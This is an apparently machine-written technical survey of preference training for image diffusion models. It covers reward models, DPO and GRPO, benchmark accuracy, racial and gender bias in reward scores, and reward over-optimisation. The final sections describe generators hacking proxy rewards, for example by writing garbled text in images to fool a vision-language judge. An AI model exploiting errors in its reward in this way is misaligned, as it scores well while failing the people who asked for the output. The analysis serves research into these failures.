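# Open problems in aligning image diffusion models with human preferences

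## How image diffusion models are trained on human preferences

A text-to-image diffusion model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until an image remains. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of captioned images, then train it further on people's judgements of which images are better. Researchers call this later stage preference training, or alignment with human preferences, and borrowed most of its methods from work on large language models.

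Many developers now use preference training, but three problems with it remain open. The automatic score that stands in for human judgement can keep rising while people like the generator's images less. The human labels used to build that score cost money and go out of date. People also disagree about which image is better, but the standard method assumes a single answer. Each problem arises from a particular step of training.

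### From noise to image

To train the model, the developer takes a real image x₀, draws random noise ε of the same size and mixes the two. Many recent models do this by flow matching, in which the mixture follows a straight line. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, write it as

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

where t runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). Along this line the picture changes at the constant rate ε − x₀, which they call the velocity. A neural network receives the noisy mixture, the value of t and the prompt, and predicts the velocity. The training loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over many images, noises and values of t.

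To generate an image, the program starts with fresh noise, then repeatedly computes the velocity with the network and moves the picture a short distance towards t = 0. Xu and colleagues use 40 such steps when they generate images for preference training. Older diffusion models mix in the noise by a different schedule, and many of them predict the noise instead of the velocity. The principle is the same: training corrupts real data, and generation undoes the corruption (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, 2026).

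Most current systems do all this on a compressed version of the picture, which saves a lot of computation. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model in which an encoder shrinks the image by a factor of 16 along each side, and a decoder restores it to full size at the end. A vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, converts the prompt into numbers that guide every denoising step.

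### What reproducing the data leaves out

The squared error is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of its training images, including the dull and badly composed ones. The loss does not include any measure of which images are better. Xu and colleagues note that it does not directly capture composition, texture, faithfulness to the prompt or coherence of style. Lamba and colleagues point to wrong counts and colours, which occur because the model optimises likelihood rather than agreement with the prompt. The error also weights all parts of the picture equally, so a sixth finger that ruins a portrait for the viewer hardly changes the error.

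Developers narrow the gap with supervised fine-tuning, a short extra round of ordinary training on hand-picked images. For Qwen-Image-2.0, this round took about 10,000 steps, after 950,000 steps of earlier training. Fine-tuning improves the model's images overall, but the training set contains only good examples and none of the model's own typical mistakes. Developers also can't supply an ideal image for every prompt. It is much easier to compare images than to produce them. For example, someone who couldn't paint a lighthouse at dawn can still say which of two pictures of it looks better.

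### One preference pair, from vote to update

Suppose the prompt is "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door". The generator makes two images from different starting noise, and a rater comparing them side by side picks image A, perhaps because the bicycle in image B has three wheels. The prompt, the two images and the rater's choice form a preference pair.

One vote says nothing about the millions of images that no rater will ever see. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a second network that gives any prompt c and image x a score r(c, x). The usual bridge from votes to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, state as

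P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(c, A)) / [exp(r(c, A)) + exp(r(c, B))] = σ(r(c, A) − r(c, B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to the score of every image for a prompt does not change the predictions.

Training the reward model means choosing its weights so that the votes become probable. For the bicycle pair the loss is

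−log σ(r(c, A) − r(c, B))

If the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.7, it gives the rater's choice of A a probability of 62 per cent, and the loss is 0.47. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 38 per cent and the loss 0.97. Each training step changes the weights to raise the chosen image's score relative to the other's, and the change is larger when the model gave that choice a lower probability.

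Some developers collect labels other than pairwise comparisons. Xu and colleagues built two reward models from the same network, one on pairs and one on absolute ratings from 1 to 5, and then trained a generator against each. The generator trained with ratings produced sharper images with fewer artefacts, and they adopted ratings throughout. This finding is suggestive at most, because their evidence is a set of side-by-side sample images. They suggest that a rating records how good an image is, whereas a comparison records only which of two is better. For Alibaba's *Z-Image* (2025), the developers split each prompt into elements such as subjects, attributes and spatial relations. Raters clicked on the elements that were wrong in the image, and the share of correct elements became the target score for following instructions.

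Once the reward model is trained, the rater is no longer involved. The generator makes new images of bicycles, the reward model scores them, and an update to the generator makes the high-scoring images more probable. The learned score is a proxy reward that stands in for the true reward, which is how the people concerned would judge the images on careful inspection.

### The objective and its optimum

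If training simply maximised the score, nothing would keep the generator close to what it had learned from real images. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty. In the form that Liu and colleagues give, training looks for the generator p that maximises

expected reward − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The reference model p_ref is a frozen copy of the generator from before preference training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(x|c) / p_ref(x|c)) over images that the trained generator produces. It is zero when each image is equally likely under both models, and it grows as their distributions differ more.

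This objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by

p_opt(x|c) = p_ref(x|c) · exp(r(c, x) / β) / Z(c)

where Z(c) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β · log Z(c) − β · KL(p ‖ p_opt). The first term does not depend on p. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when p equals p_opt. So the best generator gives each image its reference probability, multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by β.

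β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model. A large β keeps the generator close to the reference model, and as β decreases, the rewards have more influence on what it produces. If the reference model produces two images equally often and their scores differ by 0.5, as in the bicycle example, the optimal generator produces the better-scored one 1.1 times as often as the other at β = 5, 2.7 times as often at β = 0.5, and 148 times as often at β = 0.1. The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. An image with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, however high its score.

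Nobody can compute the optimum directly, because Z(c) is a sum over all possible images. Practical methods only move the model towards it, or towards something similar, and developers usually stop training early.

### Ways of using the preferences

Reinforcement learning improves a series of decisions using a reward that may arrive only at the end. DDPO and DPOK, two methods from 2023, applied it to diffusion models by treating each denoising step as a decision. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, the action is the slightly cleaner image that comes next, and the reward is zero until the reward model scores the finished image. The update raises the probability of steps that led to high scores, and DPOK adds the KL penalty. Flow-GRPO is a more recent method for flow-matching models. It generates a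 group of images for one prompt and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four images of a bicycle score 2, 3, 3 and 4, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and training moves the generator towards the last and away from the first. The method needs the probability of each step, but the ordinary flow-matching sampler is deterministic. Flow-GRPO replaces it with an equivalent sampler that adds a little fresh noise at every step, so each step follows a Gaussian distribution whose density can be calculated. The update multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the step's probability under the new generator to its probability under the old one, and clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1 to keep single updates small. All steps that produce an image share one advantage, so it can't be used to tell whether a flaw,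 such as a third wheel on a bicycle, arose early or late.

Backpropagation through the reward is more direct. Because a reward model is a neural network, a program can calculate how its score would change with each pixel of the image and, through the pixels, with each weight of the generator. ReFL (reward feedback learning) denoises to an intermediate step, predicts the clean image from there in one jump, scores it and sends the gradient back. DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning) sends the gradient through the sampling process itself, either through the whole chain or, to save memory, through only the last few steps. Each image gives these methods more detailed feedback than the single number used in reinforcement learning. But the reward must be differentiable, which rules out a rater's click or a program that counts objects. The gradient also pushes the generator toward anything that raises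 the score, whether or not it improves the image. *DreamLite* (2026), a report on a small image model for mobile devices, describes capping the reward during ReFL training, partly to limit such exploitation.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the optimal generator to express an image's reward as β · log(p(x|c) / p_ref(x|c)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the constant cancels because both images share the prompt, leaving a loss on preference pairs that contains only the generator and its frozen reference. Diffusion models offer no practical way to calculate the probability of a finished image, so Diffusion-DPO uses the denoising error instead, on the grounds that a low error on a noised image goes with a high probability for that image. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026),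 a study of filling in missing parts of images, gives the loss as −log σ(−β[(L_A − L_A,ref) − (L_B − L_B,ref)]), where L is the denoising error on the preferred image A or the rejected image B, and "ref" marks the error of the reference model. The loss falls when the trained model improves on its reference more for A than for B. The pairs can come from a fixed collection, so training does not require generating or scoring new images.

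Reward guidance steers sampling without changing the generator's weights. The logarithm of the optimal distribution is the logarithm of the reference distribution plus r/β, up to a constant. A sampler can therefore add the gradient of the reward to the direction in which the reference model would move at each step. This is an approximation, because reward models score clean images and the final image must be estimated from a noisy one. A cruder method generates several images and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods let the user change the reward or β for each image, but they require extra computation every time. Reward guidance differs from classifier-free guidance, a routine technique that runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of the prompt and doesn't use preferences, but it does interact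 with preference training. When Xu and colleagues applied it both while generating images and while updating the weights, the outputs became incoherent. When they removed it from both steps, rewards rose but the model lost styles and the likenesses of celebrities. They chose to use it only while generating images.

### Preference training in recent image models

Developers' technical reports document this kind of training in many current systems. Besides Qwen-Image-2.0, Z-Image and DreamLite, these systems include ByteDance's *Seedream 4.0* (2025), *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), *Lens* (2026) and the model in Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), a hybrid that writes text word by word but produces images by diffusion. Liu and colleagues note that the developers of an earlier model, Stable Diffusion 3 (2024), applied Diffusion-DPO to it.

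| Report | Preference training, in order | What it targets |
|---|---|---|
| *Seedream 4.0* | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Human preferences in general |
| *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* | DPO; MixGRPO (a relative of Flow-GRPO); SRPO (a reward-gradient method) and an in-house method | Distortions and artefacts first, then prompt match, realism and aesthetics |
| *Z-Image* | DPO; GRPO | Text rendering and object counts first, then realism, aesthetics and instruction following |
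| *DreamLite* | ReFL | The score of HPSv3, a public reward model |
| *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* | An adapted GRPO | Aesthetics, prompt match and portraits |
| *HiDream-O1-Image* | GRPO | Legible text, aesthetics, instruction following and reasoning |
| *Lens* | Reinforcement learning | Explicit written criteria |

Some version of GRPO is the most common choice. Developers who combine it with DPO run DPO first, to fix clear-cut errors. The Z-Image developers explain that good preference pairs for style and beauty require slow expert work, whereas a vision-language model can check whether a word is spelt correctly. They used such a model to generate the pairs for DPO, had people check them, and left style and beauty to the GRPO stage.

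Xu and colleagues report results from a public arena, a website where users vote between two images without knowing which models made them. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings. Qwen-Image-2.0's rating rose from 1115 to 1193 with preference training. On the usual Elo scale, a 78-point lead means that the version with preference training would win about 61 per cent of votes against the version without it.

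A second measurement comes from researchers other than the models' developers. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to two existing generators, FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4, using a Bradley–Terry reward combined with automatic checklists for prompt details and known faults. FLUX.2 [dev]'s rating on the Arena leaderboard rose 69 points, from about 1133 to 1202. Ideogram 4 started much higher and gained about 20 points, with a margin of error of 13 on its new rating. Most of the team works for Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, and their reward model learned from about 5 million votes cast on the same site. The gains therefore show that training can satisfy Arena's voters, but they are weaker evidence that it can satisfy other people.

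### Where the problems enter

Training starts with human preference labels. Each label takes a person's time and applies to images from the generators available when it was collected. Arena's votes, for example, were collected from April 2025 to June 2026 and cover more than 100 models, but they don't cover newer generators, which make different images with different flaws.

The labels also contain disagreement between raters, which is lost when the reward model reduces them to a score. The Bradley–Terry formula contains the prompt and the image but no term for the rater. Suppose that 60 of 100 people prefer bicycle A and 40 prefer B. The formula gives a score difference of log(60/40), about 0.41, and would give the same difference for 100 identical people who each chose A 60 per cent of the time. The optimum can then magnify the majority preference. If the reference model makes both pictures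 equally often, the ideal generator at β = 1 shows A in 60 per cent of cases, matching the vote. At β = 0.1 it shows A in 98 per cent.

The score also introduces errors. As He and colleagues point out, a reward model learns from a finite set of preferences and is accurate only for images like those in the set. Optimisation amplifies these errors, as it does majority preferences. If the proxy reward ranks one image above another and people would rank them the other way, the optimal generator produces the worse image more often, and a smaller β strengthens this effect. Training also changes which images the generator makes, and the score may not be reliable for the new ones. Ban and colleagues saw this when they trained FLUX.2 [dev] on a preference score alone, once with their own reward model and once with a public one, PickScore. In both runs the score kept rising while image quality soon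 levelled off and then fell.

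## What reward models measure and what they miss

The result of preference training depends on how closely the proxy reward, the learned score r(c, x), matches what people want. Developers usually measure this with pairwise accuracy, the share of human-judged image pairs in which the preferred image gets the higher score (50 per cent by chance).

A reward model with high measured accuracy on image pairs like those in its training set may still fail on images from other generators or for other kinds of prompt. Even if it is accurate on all of these, it may fail under optimisation, once training has shifted the generator towards whatever images score highest.

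### Why accurate rankings can give bad results

Suppose a reward model ranks nearly all of a generator's images correctly, with only small differences between their scores, but gives 8 points too many to a kind of garish image that people dislike. The generator produces such an image once in a thousand attempts. A random pair contains one about 0.2 per cent of the time, so the reward model's pairwise accuracy is at least 99.8 per cent. But the optimal generator weights images by exp(r/β), so at β = 1 the extra 8 points give the garish images about 2,980 times as much weight and raise their share of the output from 0.1 per cent to about 75 per cent. Garish images also become more common when a user generates many images and keeps the one with the highest score. The chosen image is garish 0.4 per cent of the time with 4 images and 63 per cent of the time with 1,000.

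Accuracy also depends only on which of two scores is higher, while the optimal generator depends on the size of the gap. If a developer raises the highest scores further without changing the ranking, accuracy stays the same but the optimal generator changes. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes a related mismatch, in which developers train many reward models on comparisons and then use them to score single images.

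Liu and colleagues call accuracy necessary but not sufficient, which seems right. A reward model that ranks ordinary images badly is unlikely to improve a generator, and more accurate reward models tend to give better results under light optimisation, such as picking the best of a few images.

### Accuracy across datasets

Liu and colleagues used results from three earlier papers to compare the accuracy of nine scores on five datasets. The preference-trained models among them date from 2023 and 2024. Stronger ones now exist, but researchers still use several of these older models in experiments. Bold marks a model's result on its own dataset.

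| Score | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | ImageRewardDB | Picsart | MHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 60.8 | 71.2 | 54.3 | 51.9 | 63.7 |
| Aesthetic score | 56.8 | 72.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 62.9 |
| HPS v1 | 66.7 | 73.1 | 61.2 | – | 65.5 |
| HPS v2 | 67.4 | **83.3** | 65.7 | 59.4 | 65.5 |
| PickScore | **70.5** | 79.8 | 62.9 | 62.6 | 69.5 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 70.6 | **65.1** | 60.5 | 67.5 |
| MPS | – | 83.5 | 67.5 | – | **74.2** |
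| VP-Score | 67.1 | 79.4 | 66.3 | – | – |
| Social Reward | – | – | – | **69.7** | – |

The datasets record different kinds of choice. Hired annotators ranked images for ImageRewardDB and HPD v2, crowd workers compared pairs for MHP, and users of a web app picked the image they liked for Pick-a-Pic. The Picsart labels reflect how often users of an editing site reused an image.

PickScore, MPS and Social Reward fit Liu and colleagues' conclusion that models do best on their own data, but three other models beat ImageReward on ImageReward's dataset. Some datasets are also easier than others. The CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches a text and involves no preference training, reaches 54.3 per cent accuracy on ImageRewardDB and 71.2 on HPD v2. A model's lead over CLIP is therefore a fairer measure of what it learned than its raw accuracy. A model's accuracy on its own data also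 doesn't show how well it will perform on other datasets. PickScore falls from 70.5 per cent on its own dataset to 62.9 on ImageReward's, but its lead over CLIP hardly changes (9.7 points and 8.6). ImageReward's lead varies much more: 10.8 points on its own dataset, 8.6 on Picsart, 0.3 on Pick-a-Pic and slightly below zero on HPD v2.

The aesthetic score beats ImageReward on HPD v2, even though it does not take the prompt as input. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the annotators put image quality ahead of the match with the prompt. This likely explains the result. High accuracy on HPD v2 is therefore only weak evidence that a model measures whether an image follows the prompt.

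### Results on newer images

Most public preference datasets contain images from versions of Stable Diffusion. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on images from newer generators, including GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and FLUX. Nine vision-language models judged each candidate pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped pairs on which at least 90 per cent of those judgements agreed. Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair, and the researchers removed pairs on which the annotators diverged widely or had no clear preference on average. About half the pairs passed both filters, leaving 1,000 for text-to-image generation.

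On these pairs, ImageReward agreed with the annotators 54.0 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two general-purpose models instructed to compare the images, reached 70.5 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 74.4. The annotators agreed with one another 95.3 per cent of the time. The selection process exaggerates the gap between models and people, because it removed pairs that were easy for machines or hard for people.

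In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran more recent judges on the same benchmark. They also used GenAI-Bench, an older set of about 1,700 comparisons, and a "verified" subset on which all three experts agreed with the original label.

| Judge | GenAI-Bench | GenAI-Bench, verified | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 68.8 | 78.1 | 55.0 |
| PickScore | 70.0 | 79.2 | 57.6 |
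| HPSv3 | 70.9 | 81.0 | 60.2 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-8B | 73.4 | 84.2 | 69.2 |
| RubricRM-Gen-9B | 74.1 | 84.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2 | 74.2 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9 | 84.8 | 74.4 |

HPSv3 beats GPT-5.4 by almost 7 points on the older images but loses to it by about 7 on the newer ones. Anyone who ranked the two by GenAI-Bench alone would get the order wrong for current generators. All the judges do about 10 points better on the verified subset, which suggests that many of their apparent errors involve doubtful labels or pairs on which people disagree. Such disagreement limits the accuracy that any single score can reach.

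The best specialised models in the table write out their reasoning before they decide. RubricRM, for example, lists weighted criteria for the prompt, scores both images from 0 to 4 on each, and compares the weighted sums. *RationalRewards* (2026) reports a similar advantage over open-source models that output only a score. These are the developers' own measurements, but they all favour models that write out their reasoning first.

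In *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu et al., 2026), judges that did better on the benchmark also picked better images when choosing among several candidates, which is some evidence that accuracy matters in use. But judges agreed with people less often when one generator had made both images, by up to 12 percentage points across the benchmark's tasks. Training methods such as Flow-GRPO rely on this kind of comparison, since they rank a group of images from one generator. Accuracy also varied with the kind of prompt, and the supplement reports 47 to 66 per cent on prompts from WISE, a set that requires world knowledge, and up to 78.5 per cent on another set.

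Judges can also score well on one benchmark and poorly on another. In *MJ-Bench*, an earlier test, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o was the best judge on average. On the newer text-to-image pairs, it scored only 60.3 per cent.

### Loss of visual reasoning

HPSv3 began as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that is good at identifying objects and their positions. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how preference training changed that ability. They kept the image fixed and varied the prompt, because ordinary preference pairs mix correctness with beauty. For a picture of a red bicycle against a blue door, for example, the model should score that description higher than "a blue bicycle against a red door".

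Preference training raised the model's accuracy on ImageRewardDB from 56.6 to 66.8 per cent. But accuracy fell from 83.4 to 66.9 per cent on Winoground, where the two captions arrange the same things differently, and from 97.0 to 85.9 per cent on WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations. It rose slightly on one counting test and fell by about 8 points on another. The older models PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 scored between 50 and 57 per cent on both Winoground and WhatsUp.

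Su and colleagues explain the loss by splitting the score into a part a(x) that depends only on the image and a remainder m(c, x) that depends on how well the image fits the prompt. For an ordinary pair, the difference that enters the Bradley–Terry loss is

[a(A) − a(B)] + [m(c, A) − m(c, B)]

If the preferred image in a pair is also the prettier one, a reward model can lower its loss by scoring appearance alone, without using the prompt. Comparing one image against two prompts prevents this, because the image's appearance adds the same amount to both scores and only its match with each prompt can make the scores differ.

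The two-prompt test may overstate the damage, though. Bradley–Terry training on ordinary pairs compares scores only between images for the same prompt, so a reward model could correctly detect what an image shows and still fail the test because it tends to score one caption higher than the other regardless of the image.

The results on generated images avoid this difficulty because each comparison is within one prompt. Su and colleagues converted existing visual-question datasets into about 37,000 pairs with a shared image, and mixed them with about 120,000 ordinary pairs from ImageRewardDB. Their reward model reached 66.3 per cent on ImageRewardDB, half a point below HPSv3. They then used several reward models to pick the best of 50 images from the generator FLUX.1-schnell, and scored the picks with GenEval, an automatic check of objects, colours, counts and positions. Images picked by the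 new model passed 78.1 per cent of the time, against 75.7 for the next-best reward model. When they used the reward models for reinforcement learning, the new model's advantage averaged 5.5 per cent. Reward models with nearly equal accuracy on preference pairs thus produced different generators. In one sample, a generator trained with HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on black when prompted for a flat vector logo on a white background.

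Su and colleagues tried the simpler remedies of updating only a small part of the network and averaging its weights with those of the original model, but visual reasoning still declined. Training the model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the image is good preserved much more of this ability but lowered preference accuracy by 2 points.

### Preference for the familiar image

A reward model can also choose a typical picture over a correct one. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) presents 45,400 image pairs built to isolate this error. One prompt asks for an animal beside a pond with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. Similar pairs cover objects and people.

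Two vision-language models checked that each image matched the description used to generate it. Roy and colleagues compared the visual quality of the two groups with automatic measures and found almost no difference. On 900 pairs, a majority of human annotators chose the correct image 91 per cent of the time for animals, 86 for people and 82 for objects. PickScore gave the correct image the higher score in only 32, 34 and 31 per cent of pairs. A score that ignored both the animal and the branch would favour the correct image about half the time, so PickScore systematically favoured the typical image. ImageReward did better, at 52, 48 and 62 per cent, and GPT-5 stayed between 51 and 56 per cent even when instructed to judge only correctness.

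The annotators judged which image matched the prompt better, whereas PickScore was trained to predict which image people prefer, and many users might well prefer the cat with the wrong branch. The result therefore shows that PickScore's score is a poor check of correctness, but not how often it mispredicts preferences. Roy and colleagues also trained their own model on 12,000 pairs of the same design, and it chose the correct image more than 90 per cent of the time in every category. Models can evidently learn this contrast, but success on pairs built the same way doesn't show that they judge other images well.

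### Race and gender in the score

Ordinary preference pairs rarely differ only in a person's apparent race or gender, so a reward model's accuracy on them doesn't show whether these traits affect its scores. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested this with sets of matched faces. HPS and ImageReward ranked White faces highest and Asian faces lowest on average, even when prompts contained words such as "dishonest". For occupations, scores were higher for men's faces in jobs that US labour statistics show are held mostly by men, and for women's faces in jobs held mostly by women. The matched images sometimes differed in other details, such as earrings or facial hair, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

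The researchers then tested the effect of optimising images for each reward. They used neutral prompts such as "a photo of a doctor" and searched for starting noise that produced a person of a chosen race and gender. A program then adjusted the noise to raise the reward, leaving the generator's weights unchanged. With HPS, 89.2 per cent of the people whom a classifier had not labelled White at the start were labelled White by the end. The figure was 76.1 per cent for ImageReward and 36.2 per cent for CLIP. Optimising for PickScore instead raised the share of images that a safety filter flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe, by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

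The classifier used CLIP, which may add errors, and the generators probably drift towards their usual outputs under almost any adjustment. But such drift can't easily explain why the figure for HPS was more than twice that for CLIP. The experiment covers three one-step image generators, and training the weights on preferences might produce smaller or larger shifts.

### Using a reward model as a yardstick

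Researchers also use reward models to measure whether training has worked. If they use the same reward for training and testing, the result is circular, a problem Liu and colleagues call "evaluation hacking". Training favours images that score highly, whether the images are good or the reward model overrates them.

Suppose a reward model's score for an image is the image's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. Images that score 2 points above average are then, on average, only 1 point above average in true quality, so the measured gain is twice the real one. The gap can be larger in actual training, because errors often grow as the generator's images become less like those the reward model was trained on.

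A second reward model helps check the first only if its errors are different. In the same example, suppose a second score has an equally large error, whose correlation with the first score's error is ρ. Images selected for a gain of 2 on the first score then gain 1 + ρ on the second. If the errors are uncorrelated, the second score rises by 1, which is the true gain. If the correlation is 0.6, it rises by 1.6 and seems to confirm the improvement, although more than a third of that rise is error.

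Reward models can make the same errors when they share a starting network, training data or raters with similar tastes. PickScore and HPS v2 both start from CLIP. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes ImageReward as starting from BLIP and trained on about 137,000 expert-annotated rankings. Although ImageReward and HPS started from different networks and learned from different labels, both moved most of the faces in the noise experiment towards White, so testing one with the other would have missed the shift.

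A different kind of judge offers a better check. Ban and colleagues compared their trained generator with the original on 1,000 prompts, using a vision-language model as the judge and the judging instructions from Multimodal RewardBench 2. The judge saw each pair in both orders, to reduce bias towards the first image. The generators worked from expanded prompts, but the judge received the user's original wording, so it could penalise images for details that the expansion had lost or changed. Judges of this kind still make mistakes, and they may not be independent of the reward model used in training. RubricRM, for example, was trained on criteria written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Kan and colleagues warn that it may have inherited Gemini's biases. Gemini would therefore be a poor independent check on a generator trained with RubricRM.

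### What a sound human comparison requires

Human judgements remain the standard, but a careless comparison can mislead as badly as a reward model. Raters should see the two images side by side in random order, without knowing which generator made which. Hu and colleagues hid the generators' names and collected three ratings for each pair. They also removed unclear pairs, which suits a test of judges, where each pair needs a firm answer. Doing the same when comparing two generators would distort the result, because the comparison should include prompts on which raters disagree or see no difference.

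The number of prompts matters as much as the number of raters. If two generators are equally good, a test with 100 independent votes has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so 55 wins out of 100 is weak evidence of improvement. With 1,000 votes, the margin is about 3 points. Three votes on one pair of images provide less evidence than votes on three different prompts, because the votes on one pair all depend on the same two images.

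The test prompts should not have appeared in the preference training of either the generator or the reward model. When Hu and colleagues took prompts from existing benchmarks, they used only those in test sets. Researchers also need to report who the raters were and what question they answered, because "which image matches the prompt?" and "which do you prefer?" can have different answers. Liu and colleagues note that the field still has no standard prompt set or protocol, which makes it hard to compare win rates across papers.

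## Reward over-optimisation and reward hacking

Training can make a generator worse even as its proxy reward rises, and a careful human comparison can reveal this. Researchers use two terms for this failure, often interchangeably. Reward over-optimisation means continuing to train after increases in the proxy reward stop improving the true reward. Reward hacking means exploiting errors in the proxy reward to score highly on it, with results that score worse on the true reward.

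An over-optimised generator is worse than it was earlier in its training, but it can still be better than the reference model, the copy from before preference training. A generator has hacked its reward when it is worse than the reference model.

He and colleagues give a formal definition, which they take from earlier work by Cassidy Laidlaw and others. Let J(p, r) be the average reward r of the images that a generator p produces. A proxy reward is hackable with respect to the reference model p_ref if

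J(p, r_true) < J(p_ref, r_true) for some p that maximises J(p, r_proxy)

A proxy reward is hackable if at least one generator that maximises it scores lower than the reference model on the true reward. Hackability is a property of the reward, not of any particular training run. The definition maximises the proxy reward without a KL penalty, so a developer who uses a strong penalty or stops training early can still get good results from a hackable reward.

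### How a small error grows

The formula for the optimal generator shows how much damage an error can do. Dividing the probability of one image by that of another removes the constant Z(c), which leaves

p_opt(B) / p_opt(A) = [p_ref(B) / p_ref(A)] · exp((r(B) − r(A)) / β)

The reference model might produce two images, A and B, equally often. People prefer A, but the proxy reward scores B 0.5 higher. At β = 1, the optimal generator produces B 1.65 times as often as A. At β = 0.1, it produces B about 148 times as often.

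In this example the results get worse from the start. A reward that is right about most images and badly wrong about a few gives a different pattern. Suppose that 90 per cent of the reference model's images are plain, 9.9 per cent are good and 0.1 per cent have a serious flaw. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, but the proxy reward gives them 0, 1 and 2. The optimal generator then has these average rewards:

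| Generator | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| β = 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| β = 0.25 | 1.22 | 0.26 |
| β = 0.2 | 1.56 | −0.19 |
| β = 0.1 | 2.00 | −0.99 |

The proxy reward rises steadily down the table, while the true reward peaks near β = 0.35. At β = 0.25 the generator is over-optimised but still better than the reference model. At β = 0.2 it is worse than the reference model, and the gain in proxy reward is reward hacking.

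### The first cases in diffusion models

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner et al., 2023) introduced DDPO and tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several rewards. One was the aesthetic score, given by a predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings in which most of the top-rated images contained artwork. Training on it turned natural-looking pictures of animals into drawings. Another reward was the size of the image file after compression, and the model trained on it eventually produced meaningless noise. Noise is hard to compress, so the measurement was correct, but the reward did not require the image to depict anything.

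The team also rewarded the image generator for matching the prompt. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each image, and a program scored how closely the description matched the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the trained generator began to put text in its images. One image had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Such text can mislead a vision-language model about what an image shows, so the generator could earn reward without drawing the right number of animals.

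It is hard to say whether this apparent textbook case of reward hacking meets the formal definition, which requires the results to be worse than the reference model's. If Stable Diffusion 1.4 already drew the wrong number of turtles, the count is no worse, and the only loss is the garbled writing, which would not matter to people who cared only about the count.

The word "some" in the definition causes a further difficulty. A picture of six turtles without writing might score as well as a mislabelled picture of eight. The reward would then have both good and bad optima, and it would count as hackable under the definition because of the bad ones. The reference model would partly determine which kind of picture training favours, because under the ratio formula two images with equal scores keep their original relative frequency. It therefore seems best to ask separately whether training amplified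 an error in the score and whether people like the results less than before.

It can be hard to tell whether an unexpected change in the images comes from a weakness in the reward. When Black and colleagues trained a model to generate images that match their prompts, nearly all the images became more cartoon-like, although style was not part of the reward. They suggest that the original training data may have shown animals doing human activities mostly in cartoons, or that LLaVA, which the reward relies on, may recognise simple cartoons more easily. Only the second explanation involves a weakness in the reward. The researchers left over-optimisation for future work.

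A few months later, *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, a reward-gradient method. Clark and colleagues trained the same generator on the aesthetic score, using 45 animal names as prompts. The images improved at first, then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring picture. The team calls this collapse reward hacking. But an average over individual images does not measure how similar they are to each other, so the formal definition of reward hacking does not apply if each image is good, and diversity collapse is better treated as a separate failure.

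They also trained the generator for longer on a larger set of prompts, with a weighted mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score as the reward. The trained model almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, which the original model did less than half the time. But it sometimes added elaborate detail when the prompt called for a simple style. An average reward can hide the fact that training made the model better on some prompts and worse on others.

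### Training without a KL penalty

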